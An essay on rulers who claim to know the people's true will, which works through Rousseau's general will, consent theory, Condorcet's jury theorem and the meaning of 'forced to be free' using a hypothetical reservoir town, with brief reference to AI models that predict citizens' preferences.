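# Rulers who claim to know the people's true will: Rousseau's general will, Berlin's critique, and AI models of what citizens want

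## What does it mean for a ruler to claim to know the people's true will?

Governments that describe themselves as democratic usually find out what the people want through elections and referendums. Some rulers have acted against the results and maintained that this, too, was government by the people. This report uses "the true-will claim" to mean a ruler's claim that an act contrary to what people say they want is what they really will, so that in obeying it they obey themselves. The argument about this claim goes back at least to Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which leaders of the French Revolution read and quoted. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the best-known attack on it in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. The subject has become practical again because AI systems can now predict, with some accuracy, how citizens would answer questions that nobody has asked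 them.

### A town votes against a reservoir

Suppose a town votes 600 to 400 against building a reservoir, and the mayor builds it anyway, though the vote was binding. When people object, the mayor says that the townspeople truly will the reservoir, because they want their children to have water in a dry decade, but that they misjudged the odds of drought and voted in a bad mood about taxes. The mayor does not claim an emergency or a legal power to ignore the result. On the mayor's account, the town has governed itself. This reasoning has five steps.

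1. The people say A (no reservoir).
2. Their true will is B (a reservoir).
3. The ruler knows that it is B.
4. The ruler does B.
5. Therefore the people rule themselves.

It is a matter of fact that the people said A, and the fact is easy to establish here, but other votes can be harder to interpret. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, option a wins with four of the seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, option b wins by nine points to eight. A ruler facing that result could fairly say that the votes left the people's will unclear. The reservoir ballot had only two options, so 400 is a losing total under any sensible way of counting.

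The claim that their true will is B conflates two things. Part of it is a prediction about the townspeople's idealized preference, meaning what they would want under better conditions, such as full information or calm reflection. That is a question of fact, although it concerns a situation that never happened. The political scientist James Fishkin devised a partial test, the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers questions, spends time learning and arguing about the subject, and then answers again. If a hundred townspeople were opposed before a weekend with the hydrologists and in favour after it, the mayor would have some evidence. But Revel and Pénigaud point out that such a result describes a hypothetical public will, the one a better-informed public would have, and not the actual one.

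The other part is the claim that this hypothetical preference counts as the people's will and outranks their vote. No poll could establish that, because it is a philosophical and moral claim about which wishes are a person's own and which of them ought to govern. Someone could accept every prediction the mayor makes about drought and public opinion and still deny it. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, mentions one reading of Rousseau on which a person's "actual" will is whatever the person decides, while the "real" will is what they would have decided with full information and no errors of reasoning. Calling the hypothetical decision "real" tends to hide the need for a moral argument, because the word already makes the decision people did make seem inferior.

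Whether the ruler knows B is again a factual question, this time about evidence. A mayor who guesses right by luck does not know B. Rousseau similarly wrote that even if one man's will always agreed with the will of the community, the agreement would be "the effect not of art, but of chance". Rulers in the past relied on petitions, informers and their own convictions. A mayor today could use a preference model, a statistical or AI system that predicts what a person or a population would choose or approve. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies one form, the "digital twin", in which a language model uses a citizen's recorded preferences to predict his or her preferences on proposals the citizen has not yet evaluated. With an accurate forecast of votes, the mayor would have expected 600 against. To support the mayor's case, the model would have to predict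 the idealized preference, and that prediction can't be checked against a vote.

Anyone who walks up the valley can see that the ruler does B. The conclusion that the people therefore rule themselves is a moral one, and it follows from the rest only with the further premise that people rule themselves whenever the government's acts match what they truly will, no matter who decides on those acts. Someone who thinks that ruling oneself means making the decision will reject this premise, even if the match is perfect.

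A paternalist would not take the last step. Berlin distinguished between saying that I know what is good for a man and will ignore his wishes for his own sake, and saying that he has thereby chosen it. The paternalist mayor admits to overruling 600 people and owes them a justification, but the mayor who claims to know their true will doesn't admit to overruling anyone, so the protesters seem to be protesting against themselves. Revel and Pénigaud, following the philosopher David Estlund, warn that if someone could claim that a single representation perfectly embodies what the people want, that claim could serve as a reason to silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

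### Why a ruler wants the people's consent

The mayor already has the diggers to build the reservoir and the police to deal with any resistance. The reason to want the people's agreement as well is legitimacy. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which comes from Max Weber, a government is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power meets some standard of justification, and on many accounts that means it has a right to rule, whatever anyone believes. The people's belief is useful to the mayor because townspeople who think they chose the reservoir will pay for it with less trouble, but the philosophical dispute is about the right to rule.

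Rousseau argued that force cannot give anyone the right to rule. A robber with a pistol at the edge of a wood can make a traveller hand over his purse, but the traveller has no duty to hand it over and may keep it if he can. If strength created right, the right would pass to whoever became stronger next, and calling it a right would add nothing. Nor does anyone have natural authority over anyone else, so legitimate authority can come only from agreement. Rousseau applied this even to majority rule. If a hundred people want a master and ten do not, the hundred cannot choose for the ten unless all of them agreed, at least once, to let majorities decide. So if the whole town had accepted the ballot as the way to settle the matter, the mayor has set aside an agreement that included even the 400 who wanted the reservoir.

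George Klosko's *Consent Theory* treats the consent of the governed as perhaps the most familiar answer in the Western tradition to the question of why people should obey those in power, and cites the American Declaration of Independence. Consent usually means actual consent, which people give in words, by voting or by knowingly going along. An elected mayor can claim some consent of this kind. If the reservoir ballot had been advisory, "you elected me to decide" might have been a decent answer. But the ballot was binding, and the town withheld its consent on this question. A mayor who still wants to act with consent has to find it in something other than what people said.

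Philosophers have described other kinds of consent. Immanuel Kant treated the social contract as a test of laws, not as an event. A law passes only if everyone could have consented to it. Estlund defends "normative consent," on which under certain conditions a refusal can fail to count, so authority may bind people who never agreed to it. The true-will claim is bolder than either, because the mayor in the example says that the townspeople do agree to the reservoir, while a Kantian mayor would say only that they could have.

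John Simmons argues that all such substitutes rest on a confusion between two questions. Showing that people would be better off with a state, or would agree to one under ideal conditions, helps establish whether the state is morally justified. In his view, whether a particular state has the right to impose a duty to obey depends on its citizens' actual consent. If he is right, a perfectly accurate account of the town's idealized preference might help the mayor show that the reservoir was a good idea, but it would not help show that the town had ruled itself. This standard is severe, since few governments could show that everyone under them had agreed. David Hume objected to consent theories in the eighteenth century on the grounds that states have almost always begun in violence.

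Some theories of legitimacy do not require consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham thought a law's legitimacy depends on whether it contributes to the citizens' happiness. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Either theory would let the mayor use the water as a justification. Critics reply that knowing best does not give anyone the right to decide, and the question remains disputed. But a mayor who argues this way no longer claims that the people are ruling themselves, and is again telling 600 voters that they were wrong.

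### Rousseau's problem

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) came from Geneva, then an independent city-state. His father, a watchmaker, was among the small minority of residents who were citizens and so belonged to the city's nominally sovereign assembly. Rousseau inherited this rank and was proud of it. He published *The Social Contract* in 1762, the same year as *Emile*, his book on education. The authorities in Paris condemned *Emile*, those in Geneva condemned both books on religious grounds, and Rousseau fled to escape arrest. He died eleven years before the French Revolution began, and in 1794 the revolutionaries moved his remains to the Panthéon in Paris.

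Rousseau's main concern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, is how to preserve freedom among people who increasingly depend on one another. Someone who needs other people's cooperation to live is at the mercy of what they want. People can no longer return to a solitary life, so the solution has to be political. The first chapter of *The Social Contract* begins with the line "Man is born free; and everywhere he is in chains". Rousseau then asks what could make the chains legitimate, rather than how to break them.

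Rousseau argues that people need a form of association that protects the person and goods of every member with the strength of all, and in which each "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". This seems impossible, because joining an association means accepting rules that one would sometimes rather break. His solution is for everyone to hand over all their rights to the whole community at once. The terms are then the same for all, so nobody has an interest in making them harsh, and because each person gives himself to the whole community, nobody is subject to any particular person. The members then live under the general will, which is roughly the will they share as citizens for their common interest. If the law expresses that will, and I share it, then I obey myself when I obey the law.

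The last step of the mayor's argument is appealing because Rousseau had made "they obey only themselves" the test of a legitimate state. A ruler who could pass that test without winning the vote would have legitimacy without needing the voters' agreement. Rousseau's own "people" left out women, who were subject to the laws but had no voice in making them.

Rousseau's distinction between the sovereign and the government also counts against the mayor. The sovereign is the whole body of citizens when it makes law, and the government is a smaller body that carries the law out. He compared the sovereign to a person's will to walk somewhere and the government to the feet. For him, rulers are "mere officials of the Sovereign", and the people can limit, change or take back their power whenever they like. If a ruler develops a will of his own that is more active than the sovereign's, and uses the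 public force to carry it out, there are "two Sovereigns, one rightful and the other actual", and in Rousseau's view the state has then dissolved.

A careful mayor might answer that the ballot was not an act of sovereignty. For Rousseau, a law has to be general, which means that it comes from all, applies to all, and cannot single out a particular person or thing. One reservoir in one valley is arguably a particular matter, which would make it the government's business. This answer has some force, but it defeats the mayor's own case. Under the same theory there is no general will about particular objects, so the town could have no true will about this reservoir for the mayor to know.

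Even if the vote was on something properly general, such as a rule about how the town will store and pay for its water, Rousseau holds that the mayor cannot will it on the town's behalf, because "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". Hatch finds two separate arguments behind this. First, a representative cannot be relied on to want what the people want, at least not for long. Second, and more basically, the sovereign is one particular collective being, and anyone who claims to stand in for it is a different being, who cannot exercise its will even by wanting all the same things. Better information would help only with the first problem. Rousseau did allow a ruler's commands to pass for the general will if the people are free to oppose them but stay silent, but this exception does not apply here because the town was not silent.

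All of this seems to put Rousseau on the side of the 600. Yet he also wrote that "the public wills the good it does not see" and needs someone to guide it, which is nearly what the mayor said about the drought. Which reading is right depends on what he meant by the general will and by forcing people to be free. The answers affect how we judge the Jacobins, who governed revolutionary France in the people's name, and how far Berlin's attack on freedom as self-mastery succeeds. They also bear on whether preference models supply knowledge that earlier rulers lacked, and whether a ruler who had that knowledge would thereby have the people's consent.

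## How does Rousseau's general will differ from the will of all, and who can find it out?

Suppose the reservoir town next votes on a general rule that every household pay for its water by the litre. The owner of a large orchard would prefer a flat fee, which would pass some of the orchard's water costs on to the neighbours. But the owner also lives in the town and does not want the wells to run dry in August. In Rousseau's terms, the owner has two wills about the rule. The wish to pass on the cost is a particular will, which aims at private advantage. The wish for a rule that suits everyone is the general will, which citizens have as members of the community. It aims at the common interest and is expressed in laws that bind everyone alike. If all the townspeople vote for their private advantage, the result is the will of all, which is only the sum of their particular wills.

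The political theorist John T. Scott argues in *The Identity of the General Will* that the general will is fundamentally the will each person has as a citizen. Rousseau sometimes writes as if the people were a single being with a will of its own. Scott traces this to the legal language of Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist who held that a state was a "moral person" with no existence apart from the individuals in it. Rousseau also calls the result of a vote the general will, and Scott takes him to mean that the vote declares what the citizens willed as citizens. A magistrate has three wills, one as a private individual, one as a member of the government and one as a citizen. Rousseau thought the private will is naturally the strongest and the citizen's will the weakest, which is the reverse of what a good state needs.

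### Always right, and often deceived

Rousseau writes that the general will is "always right" but also that the people are "often deceived". These statements are consistent if "right" describes what the will aims at. Scott reads the French word, *droite*, as "rightly directed", and Rousseau held that every will aims at the good of whoever has it. A sick person wants to get well but may take the wrong medicine. Similarly, people who vote as citizens aim at the common good by definition, but may be wrong about which rule serves it.

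Voters can therefore err by answering the wrong question or by misjudging the answer to the right one. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) agree on this in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, though they disagree about much else in Rousseau. Rousseau's example of the first error is a man who sells his vote. He still wants the public good, since he has to live in the state too, but his share of the damage seems small compared with the money. When asked whether a proposal is good for the state, he answers that it is good for him or for some party.

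Rousseau held that the general will stays "constant, unalterable and pure" even when everyone votes like this, though the votes no longer express it. The mayor could use that idea, because if the general will survives a corrupt vote, a ruler might seem able to discover it by other means. Rousseau's own remedy was to ensure that the assembly always asks citizens the right question and that they answer it.

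### From all, and applying to all

Rousseau thinks the general will aims at the common good partly because of how self-interest works under a general rule. When people hear that a law will apply to "each" citizen, they all think of themselves. If the orchard owner votes on a water charge that the owner must also pay, selfishness is a reason to keep the charge fair. This works only if everyone takes part in making the law and the law then binds them all, so Rousseau requires that a law come from all and apply to all. But in a note that Scott quotes, he says a will can be general without being unanimous, as long as every vote is counted.

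Particular cases remove this incentive to be fair. If the town votes on whether to fine one orchard owner, the other residents have nothing at stake that would make them fair. Rousseau also argues, more formally, that a decree about one citizen separates that citizen from the rest of the people. The rest, however numerous, are only part of the people, so their will is no longer general. When the Athenians voted honours to one man and penalties to another, he thought they were acting as a government and not as a sovereign. By the same reasoning, the sovereign can create a class of privileged citizens but cannot name its members, and it can set up a hereditary monarchy but cannot choose the king.

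General wording gives less protection than this suggests. A surcharge on every household with more than 200 fruit trees may fall on only one family, even though it names nobody. Grofman and Feld, who took part in the 1989 debate, make the same complaint about tax rules that look general but apply to only one company.

### The pluses and minuses

In his best-known attempt to explain how the general will emerges from many votes, Rousseau writes that if we take away from the particular wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains "as the sum of the differences".

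One way to read this is to split each person's will into a common part and a private part. Suppose a number measures how strongly a citizen favours a new water levy, with negative numbers for opposition. The common part is 3 for each of three citizens. The first would also profit privately from the levy (+5), while the second and third would lose a little (−2 and −3), so their wills are 8, 1 and 0. The average is 3, the same as the common part, because the private parts add up to zero.

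If the second and third citizens form a faction and take on a joint private interest of −5 each, the wills become 8, −2 and −2, and the average falls to about 1.3. The vote shifts from two in favour and one indifferent to one in favour and two against, although the common interest in the levy has not changed.

Rousseau gives no such formula, and the example works only because the private parts happen to cancel. If the third citizen's private part were −1 instead of −3, the average would be about 3.7 even without a faction. The example also fits his wording poorly, since he says that the sum of the differences remains, whereas here the differences disappear. Estlund, who calls the passage "vexing", suggests that the votes are opinions about the common good and that private interest biases each of them a little. Among many voters, opposite biases would then cancel. On this reading, the orchard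 owner is honestly trying to say what is good for the town but leans towards flat fees. According to Scott, the two wills differ in whether voters consult their private interest or their interest as citizens. If Scott is right, no calculation can turn purely selfish votes into the general will.

There may also be no common part. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable-looking conditions for every possible set of rankings. People usually cite this result against voting systems, but Estlund points out that it applies equally to the common interest, if the common interest is some function of what is good for each person, because some sets of interests have nothing in common. As a way out, he suggests that people with no common interest might not count as a political community. Rousseau similarly wrote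 that without some point of agreement "no society could exist". Grofman and Feld reply that they never meant to claim a public interest on every question. So the town may have no true will for the mayor to know, even on a general rule such as the levy.

Rousseau worried about factions because their members vote together. There are then only as many votes as there are factions, and once one faction outweighs all the others, "there is no longer a general will". He preferred no factions or, failing that, many of roughly equal size. Estlund thinks the main damage is that each member ends up voting on what is good for the faction.

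In the same chapter Rousseau says that well-informed citizens would always reach a good decision if they had "no communication one with another". The political theorist Michael Walzer took this as a wish to do away with meetings and parties. But Estlund notes that Rousseau says only that the decision would be good without communication, not that communication makes it bad. In the later *Letters Written from the Mountain*, Rousseau describes citizens stating their views and giving reasons before they vote. Waldron adds that the next sentence of the passage in *The Social Contract* is about intrigue and factions, so "communication" there may mean something closer to plotting than debate.

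### What the outvoted citizen learns

Rousseau argues that people can be free under a law they voted against because the assembly asks them whether the law conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. Each vote is an opinion on that question, and the count settles it. A voter on the losing side should conclude that "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". Rousseau adds that if that side had won, the voter would have got the opposite of what they really willed and would not have been free.

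This is the closest Rousseau comes to the mayor's reasoning, because a person's stated opinion differs from their true will and someone else knows better. But the people who know better are a majority of fellow citizens, in a vote that the loser took part in. Rousseau adds that this assumes the majority still has "all the qualities of the general will", and that when it does not, nobody is free, whichever side they take. He also thought that the more serious the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, although a majority of one may be enough when the matter is urgent. Unanimity can also be a bad sign, since fear and flattery can produce it, as they did in the Roman senate under the emperors.

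Losing a vote does not show that I was mistaken about what I prefer, but if the voters are answering a factual question, the count may be evidence about the answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem on when it is. The simplest version concerns a majority vote between two options, as *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, lists the assumptions: one option is correct, the voters decide independently, and each has the same probability of being right.

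Suppose that this probability is 55 percent. The majority in a group of three voters is then right about 57 percent of the time, rising to about 84 percent with 101 voters and above 99 percent with 1,001. This happens because individual errors partly offset one another, while the slight lean towards the truth accumulates. If the probability is 45 percent, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and with 101 voters it is right only about 16 percent of the time.

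Grofman and Feld used the theorem in 1988 to explain Rousseau's confidence in the majority. Rousseau cannot have learned it from Condorcet, whose essay came out 23 years after *The Social Contract*, and Estlund thinks it highly likely that Rousseau influenced Condorcet. On this reading, the outvoted citizen has some reason to defer to the majority, but how much depends on the margin. If both options seemed equally likely beforehand and these 101 people vote 51 to 50, the probability that the majority is right is only 55 percent, because all but one of the votes cancel out. At 56 to 45, it is about 90 percent. This fits Rousseau's demand for larger majorities on serious questions better than his remark that losing proves a person mistaken.

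The theorem can also be used to calculate how much harm factions do. Grofman and Feld take nine voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. If they vote separately, their majority is right about 73 percent of the time. If five of them agree to vote as a bloc, following whatever most of the five decide, the other four cannot change the result, and the figure drops to about 68 percent.

Waldron objects that the theorem supports pessimists about voting as much as optimists. Voters can do worse than a coin toss if they share a prejudice, and Condorcet warned that a very large assembly is likely to contain many ignorant and prejudiced people. Rousseau asked how a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it could draw up a system of laws, and Waldron reads this as doubt about voters' judgment even when they ask the right question. Condorcet proposed that ordinary people elect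 wiser ones to decide for them, which Rousseau would not accept. Waldron puts more hope in discussion. He argues that it need not break the independence assumption, because a voter persuaded by a neighbour's argument is still judging independently, while one who copies the neighbour's vote is not. Grofman and Feld agree that this is plausible, but say there is only limited evidence that discussion makes groups more accurate than the statistical effect of combining votes would alone.

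*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* raises a more basic objection. It argues that for Rousseau, the majority's opinion makes something the general will rather than merely indicating what the general will is. If so, there is no independent answer for voters to get right, and the theorem does not apply.

### A standard, a procedure, or both

Scholars disagree about whether there is such an independent answer. David Lay Williams offers a reading that Scott calls Platonic, in which the general will is something like an eternal idea that citizens try to grasp. Rousseau supports this reading when he writes that what is good is so "by the nature of things and independently of human conventions". A fixed standard would also explain how the general will can stay pure while the voters are corrupt. But Rousseau goes on to say that people need agreements and laws to turn this universal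 justice into rights and duties. Scott thinks the common good is simply what citizens seek when they vote as citizens, with nothing transcendent about it.

Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2000 that the general will is whatever results from a proper procedure. Hatch lists Sreenivasan's four conditions: the subject is fully general, the conclusions apply equally to all citizens, all citizens take part, and all of them think for themselves. This account makes sense of the outvoted citizen, because if the procedure defines the general will, the result of the vote cannot be mistaken. Hatch objects that Sreenivasan gathered the conditions from several chapters that are mostly about other things. The conditions also do not guarantee a result that serves the common good, as Sreenivasan admits. And if the general will were a procedure, it is hard to see how it could remain uncorrupted when people corrupt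 the procedure.

Christopher Bertram combines the two. As Hatch reports his 2012 account, everyone wills the common good and also has reasons to will a vote, because voting gets people to do the same thing, is fair, and is a reliable way to find out what the common good requires. Hatch wants a tighter connection. He argues that a will is a capacity to decide what to do in the light of some idea of the good, so it needs both the idea and a way of deciding. Citizens share this capacity as the justices of a supreme court share the ability to decide cases, which none of them can exercise alone.

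Reading the general will as some combination of a procedure and a standard fits the text best. If it were only a procedure, Rousseau's warning that even a majority can lose the qualities of the general will would be hard to explain, and if it were only a standard, it would be unclear why he cared so much about who votes.

### What a ruler could know without a vote

If the general will is an independent standard, the mayor could be right about it when the whole town is wrong. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, a mayor who is right about the common good nine times out of ten is more reliable than a majority vote of those 101 voters, which is right 84 percent of the time, though not more reliable than a vote of 1,001. Grofman and Feld calculate that if three members of a group of nine are right 90 percent of the time and the other six 60 percent, equal votes give the correct answer 91 percent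 of the time. Giving the three experts much more weight raises this to 97 percent. Anyone who values voting only for its accuracy therefore has a reason to give some people more say than others, and in an extreme case to give one person all of it.

On a procedural reading, there is no general will for a mayor to know unless the people vote. The mayor might forecast how they would vote, but that has no more authority than a forecast of a jury's verdict. If Bertram or Hatch is right, the mayor might know a good deal about the common good and still lack the people's decision about how to pursue it.

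Rousseau denied that private knowledge would be enough, even for the founder who drafts a people's first laws. Nobody can be sure that one person's will matches the general will, he wrote, until the proposal has gone to "the free vote of the people". He also argued that a people cannot hand its will over to anyone, and that it stops being a people if it promises simply to obey. A people can say that it wants what a particular man wants today, but it cannot say "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will", because no will can bind itself for the future.

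Joshua Cohen, who defines the general will by a shared idea of the common good, treats direct voting as a way to keep popular rule stable, not as part of popular rule itself. If he is right, a sufficiently trustworthy substitute for the vote might be acceptable. Hatch thinks the text counts against Cohen's reading, since Rousseau rules out transferring the will before he mentions that representatives are unreliable. The order of two sentences is weak evidence, but Rousseau also says explicitly, in a line Waldron quotes, that any law the people has not ratified in person is void. Rousseau did allow deputies in his proposals for Poland, but they had to vote as their constituents instructed, so they only reported a decision others had made.

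A ruler who avoids a vote may still point to the lack of protest as a sign of consent. Rousseau counted silence as consent only when people were free to object, and he described how a ruler abuses this rule. The ruler forbids assemblies in the name of public order, takes advantage of "a silence he does not allow to be broken", and counts everyone who is afraid to speak as a supporter. The decemvirs, a board of ten magistrates in early Rome, tried to stay in power this way by banning the popular assemblies. Rousseau's safeguard was a regular assembly that would meet without being summoned. It would always begin with two separate votes, on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it.

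## What did Rousseau mean by "forced to be free"?

In Book I, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau addresses the problem that a citizen who helped make a law may still refuse to obey it. He argues that the sovereign need not give its subjects any guarantee, because it consists of all of them and cannot wish to hurt them all. The subjects are less reliable, because a man may come to see what he owes the community as a gift, and think that giving it would burden him more than withholding it would harm others.

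Suppose the reservoir town has 500 households and votes for a tax of €200 on each to keep its pumps running. The orchard owner votes for the tax and then doesn't pay. He saves €200, and the other 499 households can cover his share with about 40 cents each. But if half the households do the same, the other half must pay €400 each or the pumps stop. Rousseau says that such a person wants the rights of a citizen without the duties of a subject, and that this injustice would ruin the state if it continued.

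The social contract therefore tacitly includes an agreement that "the whole body" will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will to do so. "This means nothing less than that he will be forced to be free," Rousseau writes. His reason is that this condition, "by giving each citizen to his country, secures him against all personal dependence".

The orchard owner is the easier case, because he accepted the tax. A neighbour voted against it and refuses to pay because she thinks it unjust to charge a labourer as much as the owner of an orchard. Rousseau might have sympathised with her, since he argued in his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755) that people who have only the necessities of life should pay no tax.

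### Natural, civil and moral liberty

In chapter 8, Rousseau lists what people lose and gain when they leave the state of nature, an imagined condition without government. They lose natural liberty, a right to anything they are strong enough to get, which is worth little to the weak. They gain civil liberty, the freedom to act as they like within limits the general will sets for everyone. They also gain property they hold by right and not just by force.

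Rousseau then says that "we might" add moral liberty, which makes people masters of themselves. To act on mere appetite is slavery, he writes, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". He stops there, saying that he has said too much already and that the philosophical meaning of the word "liberty" is not his subject. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) points out that Rousseau's unpublished draft of the book, the Geneva Manuscript, never names moral freedom, so he must have added the idea in revision.

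When officers make the orchard owner pay, he loses some natural liberty and keeps his civil liberty. It is much less clear whether he also gains moral liberty. Scholars who disagree about what "forced to be free" means often disagree about which liberty Rousseau had in mind.

### Protection from other people

Rousseau explained the phrase in terms of personal dependence. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he described how people came to need one another's help until each was in a sense the slave of the others, even while becoming their master. An essay in the online forum Liberty Matters (2024) traces this dependence to the division of labour, since people who specialise can no longer provide for themselves. A labourer who can get water only from the orchard owner's well has to keep the owner happy. If the town supplies the water under a law that binds everyone, the labourer depends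 on the town but no longer on the owner. Rousseau wanted this exchange, and later in *The Social Contract* he wrote that each citizen should be fully independent of the others and very dependent on the city.

Frederick Neuhouser (1993), in *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will*, argues that Rousseau connects the general will with freedom in two ways. The general will embodies citizens' freedom, because the law is their own will, and it is also a precondition of their freedom. Neuhouser calls the two underlying conceptions of freedom "subjective" and "objective". Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" fits the idea of a precondition well, because the law protects the orchard owner whether or not he appreciates it.

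Making him pay protects his neighbours, whose water would otherwise depend on his generosity. He benefits too, since the same officers would stop a richer landowner from diverting his stream. Enforcement also affects how he votes, because he has a selfish reason to keep a tax fair only if he expects to pay it.

Still, the town's legal system does not depend on one household's €200. If the owner got away with not paying this year, he would keep both the money and the law's protection. He is free because he lives under lathat officers enforce against everyone, and the payment is his share of the cost. Rousseau's sentence conflates living under enforced laws with being forced to obey them, as if compelling a man made that man free. In a footnote to Book IV, he reports that at Genoa the word "Liberty" stood over the prisons and on the chains of the galley slaves. He approves, because he thinks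 criminals prevent citizens from being free. That is a reason to think that chaining criminals makes other people freer, but it is hard to see how it frees the criminals themselves.

The neighbour gets the same protection as everyone else. Rousseau would add that if people could be their own judges on one point, they would soon claim to be so on every point, and the state of nature would continue. This gives her a reason to pay even if she is right about the tax, but it does not show that she wants to pay, and "safe" might describe her better than "free". She could also reply that if the tax drives labourers to borrow from the orchard owner, enforcing it creates personal dependence. Rousseau wanted no citizen to be rich enough to buy another, or poor enough to have to sell himself. So a law that is equal in form and enforced on everyone is not enough to prevent personal dependence.

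Tyler Loveless (2019), in *Forced to be Free*, objects that Neuhouser leaves out dependence on other people's opinions. In the *Discourse on Inequality*, people begin to compare who sings or dances best, and soon everyone wants to be looked at. Loveless thinks equal standing under the general will is meant to relieve this pressure. It may do so where people compete for political power, but the orchard owner can pay his tax in full and still worry about what the town thinks of his singing.

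### A person's better will

If "free" means moral liberty, compulsion frees the orchard owner from his own greed. Rousseau's translator G. D. H. Cole read the sentence this way and compared it to Kant's idea that a person's higher, more rational will commands the lower nature.

Rousseau supports this reading when he says that a man who sells his vote still wants the public good, even as he acts against it. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* likewise treats the free rider of Book I as someone who knows what is right but is too weak to do it. Enforcement then holds him to his earlier choice, as the ropes held Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. Rousseau argues similarly that people who want protection from murderers accept the death penalty for themselves if they commit murder, because "He who wills the end wills the means also." This reading fits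 the orchard owner well, because he expressed his better will when he voted for the tax and nobody has to guess at it.

But Ulysses gave an order, whereas the undertaking in the social contract is tacit. And moral liberty requires people to prescribe the law to themselves, which an officer cannot do for them. Rousseau had already written, in chapter 3, that to yield to force is "an act of necessity, not of will". The town can take €200 from the owner without making him want to pay. At most, regular enforcement might help him form the habit. The passage on the death penalty is also less helpful than it first seems. Rousseau goes on to say that the criminal has stopped being a member of the state and that the state kills him as an enemy, which it would be odd to describe as setting him free.

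The neighbour fits this reading less well, because she refuses out of a belief about what is fair, not out of greed. To say that compulsion serves her better will, we have to suppose that she wants whatever is fair, that the tax is fair, and that she therefore wants the tax without knowing it. Hatch illustrates the ambiguity with a person who wants to follow the best diet. If the best diet is Mediterranean, he in a sense wants a Mediterranean diet, but he may not know it. Hatch applies the point to the people as a whole, who will the common good from the start but will a particular law as such only once they have deliberated and voted for it.

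Hatch thinks the vote can make the law the neighbour's own if she cares more about deciding together than about getting her way. A musician who slows down for a partner need not feel she has lost, because she wanted them to play the piece together. A citizen with this attitude is a co-author even of laws she voted against, while someone who thinks of her vote as a share in a company is an author only in a weak sense. This is plausible when the town disagrees about where to put a pump, but harder to accept when someone thinks a law is unjust, because she would have to treat her own judgment about justice as provisional until the votes are counted.

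Hatch adds that citizens do not accept the result unconditionally. If landowners passed the tax to protect themselves, the vote did not express the general will, and Rousseau's clause gives no reason to compel the neighbour. Rousseau says that a government that usurps the sovereign's power can force citizens to obey, but they have no obligation to. Robin Celikates (2012), in *Rousseaus philosophischer Anarchismus*, even places him among the "a posteriori" philosophical anarchists, who think roughly that a state could have a right to obedience but that existing states generally lack it. But Rousseau gives the neighbour no way to establish that the majority is wrong. He makes the sovereign the sole judge of what the community needs from its members.

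### Work that citizens do on themselves

In *The Force of Freedom*, Steven Affeldt (1999) connects the sentence with Rousseau's account of how a "stupid, limited animal" becomes a human being with moral freedom. On this reading, the forcing is ongoing work that citizens do on themselves. Chapter 8 supports this reading. Rousseau says there that when people enter civil society, each man is "forced to act on different principles" and has to think about what is right before he follows his inclinations. The pressure comes from the man's own sense of duty, and Rousseau mentions no officers enforcing it.

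This also fits the idea that a general will lasts only as long as people keep willing it. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* quotes a passage from the Geneva Manuscript in which Rousseau says that today's law should be an act of today's general will, not yesterday's. The orchard owner would then need to do more than vote for the tax once. Each year, when the bill came, he would have to ask himself what he wanted every household to do, and then do it. If officers have to collect the money, he is not yet free in this sense.

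The neighbour seems more reasonable on this reading than on the others. She is asking whether the tax is fair to everyone, as a citizen should, and her refusal may lead others to reconsider their votes. Yet chapter 7 describes a whole body compelling one person who refuses, which sounds much more like tax collection than self-discipline. If the town reconsiders and she still refuses, someone has to decide whether to take her €200.

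The reading about dependence fits chapter 7 best because it relies on the reason Rousseau gives there. On that reading, people who live under equal laws that protect them from one another can fairly be called free. But calling the orchard owner free when the officers arrive strains the word, and calling someone free when they compel her against her conscience strains it more.

### Who does the forcing

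Although Rousseau writes that "the whole body" does the compelling, his theory doesn't allow it to do so directly. The sovereign can make only general laws, and taking €200 from one orchard owner is a particular act. He admits the difficulty when he discusses punishment, and answers that the sovereign can confer the right to condemn a criminal but cannot exercise it. So the citizens make the law and officers apply it. The officers may use the same force to impose their own wishes, and Rousseau thought even the best governments tend to end up this way.

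In Rousseau's theory, a single person can be the government. If a mayor collects a tax that the town voted for, and pays it too, the argument for compulsion still applies. But if the mayor imposes a water law that the town has rejected, claiming that the town truly wills it, everyone depends on one person's decision, which is the condition that forcing people to obey the law was supposed to prevent. Rousseau says that a man who had enslaved half the world would still be only an individual with a private interest, a master ruling slaves rather than a people.

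The mayor might be fair and well informed. But Hatch imagines a couple who agree about what is good for them both. One partner then replaces the television without telling the other. Even if the other later accepts the reasons, one partner made the decision without the other, so it was not the couple's decision.

The mayor could find the most support in the interpretation that appeals to a better will. If compulsion frees people whenever it makes them do what they would rationally want, it does not seem to matter who compels them. Cole avoided this conclusion by holding that doing what is best for the community realises the general will only if the community as a whole has also willed it.

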